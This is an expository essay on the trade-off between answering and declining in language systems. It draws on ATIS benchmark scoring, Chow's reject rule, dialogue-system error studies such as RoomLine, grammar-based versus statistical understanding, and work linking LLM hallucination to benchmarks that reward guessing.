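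*DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results*, by Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, gives the counts for the other 687 questions. In this part of the test, the systems worked from written transcripts, so speech recognition errors could not affect the results. The table leaves out a second entry from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU).

| Entrant | Right | Wrong | No answer | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
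| CMU | 582 | 102 | 3 | 30.1% |
| SRI | 533 | 60 | 94 | 31.1% |
| MIT | 551 | 87 | 49 | 32.5% |
| BBN | 527 | 73 | 87 | 33.9% |
| Paramax | 311 | 122 | 254 | 72.5% |
| AT&T | 378 | 209 | 100 | 75.4% |

CMU won with a system that almost never declined to answer, even though the scoring was meant to discourage wrong answers. Its lead over SRI depended on the exact penalty for a wrong answer. SRI would have come first if a wrong answer had counted 2.2 times as much as a missing one.

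*Spoken Language Understanding using the Hidden Vector State Model* (He and Young, 2005) classes the CMU, MIT and SRI systems as hand-built and AT&T's as statistical. The system that declined least was hand-built, but so was one that declined on 14% of questions. AT&T's system declined on 15% and still gave more wrong answers than any other. How often a system declined evidently depended on where its developers set the cut-off as well as on how they built it.

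Because of the double weight on wrong answers, a system that got most questions wrong could score worse than 100%. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, reports that in November 1992 a Canadian entrant, INRS, had a weighted error of 101.5% on the transcripts. In the speech test, its unfinished recogniser returned no words, so the system answered nothing and scored 100%.

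### Seven settings of one system

Comparing entrants mixes up how cautious a system is with how good it is. Appelt and Jackson separated the two by running SRI's system on the same 687 questions at seven settings.

The system looked for key nouns and phrases. It would turn *Show me the nonstop flights from Boston* into a completed flight form, with Boston as the origin and zero stops. The form's score was roughly the share of the question's words that the system had accounted for. The system declined to answer if the score fell below a cut-off, which was 0.85 in the official test.

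Many questions depended on earlier ones, so the system also multiplied the scores of successive questions. If three questions in a row score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95, each passes on its own, but their product is 0.81. That is just under the official limit of 0.82, so the system stops answering. In the official test, once the system had failed on one question, it refused every later one until the user clearly started a new topic. Appelt and Jackson called this "a ridiculous way for a system to behave" with a real user, but early trials had suggested that it would give the best score.

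It didn't. These are four of the other settings:

| Setting | Right | Wrong | No answer | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 480 | 38 | 169 | 35.7% |
| Usually answer | 538 | 60 | 89 | 30.4% |
| Always answer | 554 | 72 | 61 | 29.8% |
| Boldest | 565 | 98 | 24 | 32.0% |

"Always answer" and "usually answer" kept the official cut-off score of 0.85 but continued after a failure. "Usually answer" skipped questions that clearly referred back to an unanswered one, for instance with a pronoun. The least cautious setting also accepted forms with almost any score, and the most cautious required a nearly perfect one.

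The weighted error of the most cautious setting is (169 + 2 × 38) / 687, or 35.7%, and that of the boldest is (24 + 2 × 98) / 687, or 32.0%. To find the weight at which they would tie, let a wrong answer cost *k* times as much as a missing one:

169 + 38*k* = 24 + 98*k*, so *k* = 145 / 60 ≈ 2.4

The cautious setting is the better of the two only if a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a missing one.

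With speech as input, the same two settings were less than one point apart, at 47.5% and 46.6%, although the least cautious one answered 68 more questions. Appelt and Jackson considered this an advantage, because a measure that caution barely affects is a fairer test of how much of the subject a system covers. But a user would notice 68 extra answers, 31 of them wrong. They also warned that another set of questions might rank the settings differently, and were confident only that the most cautious one was unlikely to come out best.

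When SRI used the system to collect recordings from the public, it chose a setting closer to the boldest one, typically a cut-off of 0.5. The theory was that an imperfect answer would hold people's interest better than repeated messages that the system didn't understand. Appelt and Jackson report no test of this.

### When to answer

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single question. Let *p* be the chance that the system's answer is right. Declining costs 1. Answering costs nothing if the answer is right and *k* if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*k*. Answering is the better choice when

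(1 − *p*)*k* < 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*k*

This is a simple form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads printed characters should reject one.

| Cost of a wrong answer (*k*) | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |

Suppose a caller said either *Boston* or *Austin*, and the system gives Boston a 60% chance. It should show the Boston flights if a wrong answer is twice as bad as no answer, but decline to answer if a wrong answer is ten times as bad.

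The rule also explains SRI's results. Each step towards a bolder setting added some answers, and we can work out how many of the added ones were right:

| Change of setting | Answers added | Right among them | Worthwhile if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious to usually answer | 80 | 58 (73%) | 3.6 |
| Usually answer to always answer | 28 | 16 (57%) | 2.3 |
| Always answer to boldest | 37 | 11 (30%) | 1.4 |

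With a weight of 2, an added answer has to be right more than half the time to be worth giving. The first two steps pass that test and the last one fails it, which is why "always answer" came out best. (These are net figures, since a change of setting may also have turned some right answers into wrong ones.)

The rule needs a reliable value of *p*. SRI's score was the share of words a form accounted for, and a form that accounts for 85% of the words doesn't have an 85% chance of being right, so the developers had to find a good cut-off by experiment. The rule also treats each question separately, but in a conversation, declining one question can leave the system unable to interpret the next, and an undetected mistake about the destination can spoil every answer that follows.

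### What it costs to miss an error

A footnote in the paper by Hirschman and colleagues reports an estimate of *k* from an experiment with one ATIS system. Users detected an error before asking their next question in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, they took several turns of the conversation to recover. From this the experimenters estimated *k* at 1.25, well below the official weight of 2.

The footnote doesn't show the calculation, but a simple one fits. Assume that an error the user notices at once costs the same as a missing answer, because either way the user has to ask again. Call the cost of an unnoticed error *u*. Then

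0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *u* = 1.25, so *u* = 3.5

A loss of three or four turns agrees with the footnote's "several". If users had noticed only half of the errors, the weight would have been 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.5, or 2.25. The same wrong answers would then have counted nearly twice as much, only because fewer users noticed them.

At a weight of 1.25, SRI's boldest setting beats all the others, and a system should answer whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. That threshold seems reasonable when the user is looking at a table of flights, where a wrong city or date is often easy to see.

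But the estimate counts only wasted turns in a laboratory exercise, and leaves out real consequences such as flying to the wrong city. Even when users catch most errors, guessing is safe only if the errors they miss do little harm. If an unnoticed error does 100 times as much harm as a missing answer and users catch 90% of errors, the weight is 0.9 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9, and the system should answer only when it is at least 91% sure.

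### What happened when the weight went

The organisers dropped the double weight for the December 1993 test, so a wrong answer counted the same as a missing one. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1994), in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, write that the programme manager at ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had reconsidered the weight during the year, but they give no reason. Dahl, Bates and colleagues (1994), in *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task*, call this the main change in that year's evaluation and don't explain it either. The estimate of 1.25, which appeared in March 1993, would have supported a lower weight, but neither paper mentions it.

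Under the rule, with *k* equal to 1, a system should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Pallett and colleagues observed that most developers seemed to have changed their strategies, and that systems now made little use of "No Answer". On transcripts, BBN's system had declined 13% of questions in February 1992 and 8% that November. In December 1993 each of BBN's two entries declined one question out of 773. MIT's share fell from 7% to zero. CMU had hardly ever declined. Ward and Issar report in *Recent Improvements in the CMU Spoken Language Understanding System* that its hand-written grammar now gave a wrong answer to 9.3% of the questions, the best result of the year.

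Better systems would have declined less often anyway, so the new scoring doesn't explain the whole change. But improvement alone is hard to accept as the reason for a drop from 8% to almost nothing in a year, particularly as about 15% of the answers from BBN's better entry were wrong. Entrants without government funding generally still declined more often. Unisys, for example, left 172 questions unanswered, although this no longer brought any benefit.

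The new scoring rewarded attempting an answer more than the old scoring did, as a bug in SRI's entry shows. SRI's system had a fallback that tried to answer when the main analysis failed, but the bug overwrote the fallback's results with "No Answer". Fixing it replaced 47 missing answers with 28 right ones and 19 wrong ones. The fix cut the error from 21.9% to 18.2% under the new scoring, but would have cut it only from 35.7% to 34.5% under the old scoring, about a third as much.

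The 1993 results provide little evidence about whether statistical systems were more likely to guess. By then, AT&T had combined its own speech recogniser with CMU's hand-built language system. BBN was developing a statistical method, the hidden understanding model, which finds the most likely meaning for a string of words (Miller, Bobrow and colleagues, 1994, *Hidden Understanding Models of Natural Language*), but the published results don't identify either BBN entry as using it. Like a statistical parser, such a system declines to answer only if its developers add a cut-off, and the 1993 scoring gave them no reason to add one.

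### Language models and the incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots still invent answers after training because developers train and select them for high scores on tests that reward guessing. Most of the benchmarks that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it will score higher than a model that says it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues trace many invented answers to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text and can't infer arbitrary facts that it has rarely or never seen.

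Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct points for mistakes. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A mistake therefore loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

This is the answer-or-decline rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + *t* / (1 − *t*), which equals 1 / (1 − *t*). This second loss is *k*, so *t* = 1 − 1/*k*. The ATIS double weight corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Kalai and colleagues add the step of telling the model the threshold in advance, so a tester can raise it and check whether the model declines more often. They also want mainstream benchmarks to include the deductions, because a separate test of invented answers does little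 good if all the others reward guessing.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave 51 more answers than the other model, with only 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Those extra answers are worthwhile only if a wrong answer is less than 1.04 times as bad as a missing one. By comparison, SRI's most permissive setting got 59% of its extra answers right. But o4-mini and the other model are separate models, not two settings of one, so part of the gap may come from other differences between them.

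The proposal faces good objections. No single threshold suits everyone, since a person collecting ideas for a quiz can tolerate mistakes that a pharmacist can't. Few people would think to state a threshold when they ask a question. A long reply may contain twenty claims of which two are wrong, and a scheme with only right, wrong and "I don't know" can't mark it well. ATIS had the same difficulty, because its scoring program had no category for partly right answers. Companies may also fear that people will abandon a chatbot that often declines to answer, much as SRI feared losing its callers' interest.

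It is also hard to prove that scoring causes the guessing, because developers change many things between models. ATIS offers some support, since the same groups' systems largely stopped declining to answer after the scoring changed. But SRI's developers could make their system answer more often by changing a few numbers, whereas a language model has to learn when to decline. Deducting points for wrong answers will help only as far as the model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

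Some newer benchmarks do deduct points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, which is the same double weighting of wrong answers that ATIS used. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led the first published results with 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

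## Do people notice silent errors?

People notice a wrong answer when they can compare it with something they already know. In the ATIS experiment, users caught 90% of errors before their next question, but they knew what they had asked. Someone reading a translation from a language they don't know can judge it only by the translation itself and common sense.

Much of the evidence comes from spoken dialogue systems, because a single conversation with one can contain both visible failures and silent errors.

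### Not understanding and misunderstanding

Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, distinguish two ways a listener can go wrong. In a non-understanding, the listener can't settle on one complete interpretation, because she finds none or can't choose among several. She knows this has happened, so she can ask. In a misunderstanding, she settles on an interpretation the speaker didn't intend and, at least at first, doesn't realize it's wrong.

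In a dialogue system, a non-understanding is a visible failure and a misunderstanding is a silent error. METEO's rejection of ambiguous sentences would count as a non-understanding, since its parser found several interpretations.

People often discover a misunderstanding because the conversation continues. In a recorded example that Hirst and colleagues reprint, someone asks what "that weird creature over there" is. The other person checks that they mean the thing in the corner and replies that it's just a fern. The first speaker says they meant the one to the left of it, which turns out to be the television aerial. The first speaker could catch the mistake because the answer was about the wrong object.

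Suppose a caller asks a telephone system to book a meeting room for Thursday morning. If the system can't interpret the recording, it plays an apology and prompts the caller for the day. The caller repeats "Thursday", and the booking goes ahead one turn late.

If the system recognizes "Thursday morning" as "Friday morning", it searches for rooms that are free on Friday and offers one with a whiteboard and space for 20 people. The room is what the caller wants, so they accept. The offer doesn't mention the day, so the caller discovers the mistake only on Thursday, when they arrive and find another meeting in progress.

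Designers guard against this by having the system confirm what it heard. It can ask "Did you say Friday?" or include the day in its next question, as in "How many people will be coming on Friday?" Either way, the caller gets a chance to spot the error, but the conversation takes longer.

### What each error cost

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, measured both kinds of error in RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms. Their 46 participants attempted up to ten bookings each and spoke to the system 8,278 times in total. RoomLine failed to understand 17.0% of these turns and misunderstood 13.5%.

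From 205 of the conversations, they estimated how each kind of error affected the chance that a caller would complete the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = 5.28 − 7.41*N* − 16.62*M*

*N* is the share of turns that the system did not understand and *M* is the share that it misunderstood. Putting some values into the formula gives:

| Not understood | Misunderstood | Chance of success |
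|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 10% | 89% |
| 10% | 20% | 77% |

A misunderstanding did 2.24 times as much damage as a non-understanding (16.62 / 7.41). This is close to the double weight in the ATIS scoring and well above the 1.25 that the ATIS experiment suggested. One possible reason is that ATIS users could look over a table of flights, while RoomLine's callers had to catch mistakes by ear.

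The ratio is only approximate because both coefficients have large margins of error. The formula also can't show that the errors caused the failures. RoomLine misunderstood 22.5% of what non-native speakers said and completed 44.1% of their tasks, compared with 9.8% and 85.2% for native speakers. Some of the non-native speakers might have struggled for other reasons too.

Noticing a misunderstanding didn't always help callers. They said things like "You got the wrong day!" and "The time is wrong", but RoomLine had no way to handle such corrections and failed to understand them.

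A non-understanding leaves the system free to choose what to do next, and this choice made a large difference. For half of the participants, RoomLine picked at random from ten responses. Bohus and Rudnicky counted a response as successful if the system correctly understood the caller's next turn:

| Response to a non-understanding | Success |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explain the situation and what the caller can say | 58.5% |
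| Ask the same question again | 49.2% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

Asking people to repeat themselves, the obvious response, was nearly the worst. If the caller used a word the system doesn't know, saying it again won't help. The system can move on instead, but only when there is another way to reach the same goal. For example, if it couldn't understand that a caller wanted a small room, it would start describing rooms one at a time.

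### Regular users and newcomers

Whether a hand-written grammar or a statistical system serves people better depends partly on how well they know what the system accepts. In *Comparing grammar-based and robust approaches to speech understanding*, Knight, Gorrell and colleagues (2001) built one of each to control devices in a home. In the first, a hand-written grammar limited which sentences the recogniser could return. The second used a statistical recogniser, trained on recordings collected with the first system, and a parser that assembled a meaning from whatever phrases it could find.

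The statistical system did considerably better when people spoke freely. For trained users, Knight and colleagues reported that the two systems were similarly accurate on individual details of a command. In *A Methodology for Comparing Grammar-Based and Robust Approaches to Speech Understanding* (2005), Rayner, Bouillon and colleagues describe the same experiment but report that the statistical system got the meaning wrong considerably more often for experienced users. Manny Rayner worked on both papers, and the two accounts may be compatible, since a command with one wrong detail is wrong as a whole.

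A grammar helps experienced users because it rules out most of the sentences that a recogniser might confuse with theirs. The same restriction hurts newcomers when they say something the grammar doesn't allow, because the recogniser can't return it. A statistical recogniser may still get enough of the words right to identify the command.

Both systems did very badly with newcomers, so the advantage there was less useful than it sounds. The scoring was also too strict. It counted *Switch off kitchen light* as a misunderstanding of *Switch off the kitchen light*, though both commands would have turned off the same light.

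Rayner and colleagues ran a cleaner test with MedSLT, a program that translates a doctor's spoken questions for a patient. They built a grammar-based version and a statistical one from the same 575 example sentences. Twelve English speakers played the doctor and tried to diagnose a headache. The grammar covered 417 of the 870 things they said.

| What the speaker said | Wrong or no meaning, grammar | Wrong or no meaning, statistics |
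|---|---|---|
| Covered by the grammar | 18.5% | 28.1% |
| Not covered | 87.9% | 89.0% |

Here the statistical version had no advantage even on sentences outside the grammar. It got more of their words right, but not enough to recover the question. This isn't a strong test of what statistics could do, because the statistical version had only 575 examples to learn from, while the system in the 2001 experiment had about 4,000.

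How freely people speak also depends on what a system asks them. Gordon and Passonneau's *An Evaluation Framework for Natural Language Understanding in Spoken Dialogue Systems* compared hand-written and statistical methods on requests for bus times and library books, with simulated recognition errors. The bus system asked narrow questions, and its callers averaged 4.4 words per sentence, compared with 9.1 for library callers. With one word in five misrecognised, the hand-written grammar was better at identifying what bus callers wanted (0.87 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect) but much worse for library callers (0.58 against 0.90). With four words in five wrong, the grammar was no longer better on bus requests.

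### Learning to stay within the limits

A grammar that works well for experienced users is of little use if nobody can become experienced. In the 1960s, William Watt, a linguist at the US National Bureau of Standards, raised this problem in *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars*. He imagines an American archaeologist meeting a French colleague who speaks a little English. The American tries a simple sentence, finds that it works, and tries others like it. Sooner or later he uses a construction that the Frenchman doesn't know.

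Someone using a small computer grammar of English is in the American's position. If the program accepts *Is a neuron here?*, they will assume that it also accepts *Is there a neuron here?* Watt thought a programming language would be easier to stay within, because its users don't have a lifelong habit of saying things in other ways. His remedy was to predict which sentences people would try next and include those in the grammar. He acknowledged having no experimental evidence for this account.

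In 1968 Watt called a computer language "habitable" if people can express themselves in it "without straying over the language's boundaries into unallowed sentences". Hone and Baber (2001), in *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers*, quote this definition and test two ways of making a speech system habitable. In the first study, a cash machine displayed the words it would accept, but people still made several kinds of error. In the second, people made fewer errors with a telephone banking system that read out a menu than with one that asked "what service do you require?"

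People can also learn a system's limits from its refusals. In *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, Zoltan-Ford (1991) asked 48 adults to manage a company's stock records by typing or speaking to a computer. A hidden experimenter actually read or heard their messages and entered the commands. For half of the participants, the computer accepted requests in any wording, while for the others it accepted only messages worded like its own.

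One version rejected *I wish to input a new item* but accepted *I need to input an item*. After a rejection, it displayed an error message containing the words that would have worked: "Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?" Over 30 tasks, about 90% of first attempts in the group using this restricted version matched the computer's style, compared with 35% in the other group. By the last ten tasks, the restricted group got more than nine in ten right the first time.

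The unrestricted group had little reason to learn, because everything they typed or said worked. People would learn even less from a real statistical system, since it answers odd wording whether or not it has interpreted it correctly. The restricted participants did learn, but they had an average of about 10.5 messages refused. Participants in both groups nevertheless felt more positive about computers afterwards.

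In MedSLT, some participants could use a help feature that responded to each utterance with a few similar sentences that the grammar covered. It chose these with the statistical recogniser, which could often pick up some words of a sentence outside the grammar. Rayner and colleagues ran every recording through both versions and compared the first and last quarters of each session:

| Version | Help | Failures, first quarter | Failures, last quarter |
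|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Off | 58.6% | 52.1% |
| Grammar | On | 63.1% | 45.9% |
| Statistics | Off | 65.8% | 58.1% |
| Statistics | On | 64.1% | 56.0% |

People's speech moved towards what the grammar covered, and did so faster with help. Only six people had the help feature, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result agrees with the stock-records experiment. People learn most from a refusal when it comes with an example of what to say. They learn much less from help they must ask for. RoomLine's users knew they could say "Help" at any time, but in a group of 226 conversations they did so in only seven.

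Some users are also far more willing to learn than others. *Comparison of Grammar-Based and Statistical Language Models Trained on the Same Data* (Hockey and Rayner, 2005) describes Clarissa, a voice system that guided astronauts on the International Space Station through written procedures. Its designers chose a grammar partly because the astronauts would have time to learn it. In tests, the grammar version misinterpreted 6.0% of commands and the best statistical version 9.6%. Most of those commands came from the system's own developers, because astronauts' time was scarce. Members of the public did far worse than the astronauts, and Hockey and Rayner decided not to use their recordings. Leaving them out was reasonable for a space station system, but it would be a poor way to test a telephone system meant for the public.

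### Checking a translation you can't read

A doctor who uses MedSLT can't tell whether the French or Japanese translation is right. The early version therefore displayed the English words it had recognised, and the doctor could accept them or cancel. *Comparing Rule-Based and Statistical Approaches to Speech Understanding in a Limited Domain* (Rayner, Bouillon and colleagues, 2004) tested how well this worked, with three judges standing in for the doctor. The judges compared what people had said with what each version had recognised, and later rated the French translations of the sentences they had accepted.

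| Out of 524 utterances | Grammar | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition rejected | 283 | 207 |
| Accepted, but no translation | 2 | 94 |
| Accepted and translated | 239 | 223 |
| Bad translations (average of three judges) | 10 | 22 |

The statistical version's recogniser got 24% of words wrong, against 37% for the grammar version's, and judges accepted more of its sentences. But about 63% of those accepted sentences led to a usable translation, compared with about 95% for the grammar version.

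People couldn't tell which recognition errors mattered. They soon learned that a lost *the* did no harm, so they let small mistakes pass. But when someone asked *is the frequency of the headaches increasing*, the statistical version recognised *does the frequency of the headaches increasing*, which looked close enough to accept but which the program could not translate. The grammar version recognised only sentences it had rules for, so accepting a plausible one nearly always worked. Rayner and colleagues observed that most people enjoyed using the grammar version and found the statistical one frustrating.

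Most of the statistical version's extra failures were visible, since it gave no translation for 94 sentences. A cruder fallback translator would have filled those gaps, but probably with more silent errors. In an earlier speech translator, 5% of rule-based translations were clearly wrong, compared with 11% of phrase-by-phrase ones and 22% of those made by the crudest method.

A year later, the group changed MedSLT to work out the meaning of a question and translate that meaning back into English for the doctor. The doctor could then check the program's interpretation as well as the words it had recognized. With either version, fewer than 1% of utterances in the new test passed this check and then received a bad French or Japanese translation. Rayner and colleagues withdrew their earlier conclusion that the grammar was more predictable. The comparison with 2004 isn't exact, because the software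 and the judging had also changed, but it suggests that a good check can matter more than the choice between rules and statistics.

The back-translation can't reveal every mistake, because the system may still make an error afterwards, when it turns the meaning into French. It also helps only the doctor, since the patient hears the question in French and can't compare it with the English.

### Why clumsy output was a useful warning

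A reader who doesn't know the source language can judge how a translation sounds but not whether it is faithful. Suppose a medicine label in that language says to take the tablets after meals. One program translates this as *The tablets after the meal to take*, and another as *Take the tablets before meals*. Only the first gives the right instruction, but many readers would be more suspicious of it.

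Judging accuracy by fluency was still sensible with older translation programs, because the same weaknesses often damaged both grammar and meaning. A statistical translator had to build its output for an unfamiliar sentence from short pieces that might not fit together. The resulting clumsy wording gave readers a reason to be careful, although nobody had designed it as a warning. It probably also accounted for some of the drop in scores on editorials in the 2006 competition.

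Neural translators weakened this warning because their output is fluent even when the meaning is wrong. They also make fewer mistakes on most text, so readers are right to trust them more on average. But when a smooth sentence is wrong, the reader has no reason to check the original or ask someone who can read it. Rule-based programs could also make this kind of error, for instance when a gap in the grammar left only the wrong reading of *The nurse phoned the patient from Leeds*.

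People check output when checking is easy. Zoltan-Ford's participants said they were unsure at first whether the computer had understood them, so they called up records they had just changed. Those who typed stopped after a few checks came out right. Those who spoke were equally convinced by then but kept checking because it took so little effort. In the later tasks, they called up nearly twice as many records as the typists. If a few correct results are enough to stop most people from checking, most users of a system that does well on familiar text will have stopped by the time the text changes.

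Chatbots accept almost any wording, but users can still ask for something that a particular chatbot can't do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) analyzes real conversations about programming, in which some users appeared to expect web access, the ability to run code or non-text output from chatbots that didn't offer them. Some may also have been confused about how much information it takes to find a fault in a program. An old command system would have rejected a request that it had no function for, but a chatbot can reply to one in confident prose. A user who believes that the chatbot has run the code has less reason to run it themselves.

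### Too many refusals

Visible failures are worth having only if there aren't too many of them. Bohus and Rudnicky used non-understandings alone to predict success, and estimated that if these rose from 10% to 30% of turns, a caller's chance of completing a task would fall from 90% to 52%. One failure also makes another more likely, because people get frustrated and start to speak unnaturally. SRI's developers had chosen a bold setting for their public ATIS system to avoid putting people off in this way.

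Some of RoomLine's non-understandings were deliberate. When it had an interpretation but little confidence in it, it told the caller that it hadn't understood. This happened on 7.1% of turns, made up of 4.2% where the interpretation was wrong, so the system avoided a misunderstanding, and 2.9% where it was right.

If a misunderstanding costs *k* times as much as a non-understanding, each correct rejection saves *k* − 1 and each false one costs 1. The rejections were worthwhile if

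4.2(*k* − 1) > 2.9, which means *k* > 1.7

They were, by Bohus and Rudnicky's estimate of 2.24. But in about one in six cases where RoomLine reported a failure to understand, it had understood correctly. Callers can't tell these false alarms from real failures. Someone who says "Thursday morning" clearly and hears an apology may conclude that the system doesn't accept those words, and switch to a phrase it can't handle.
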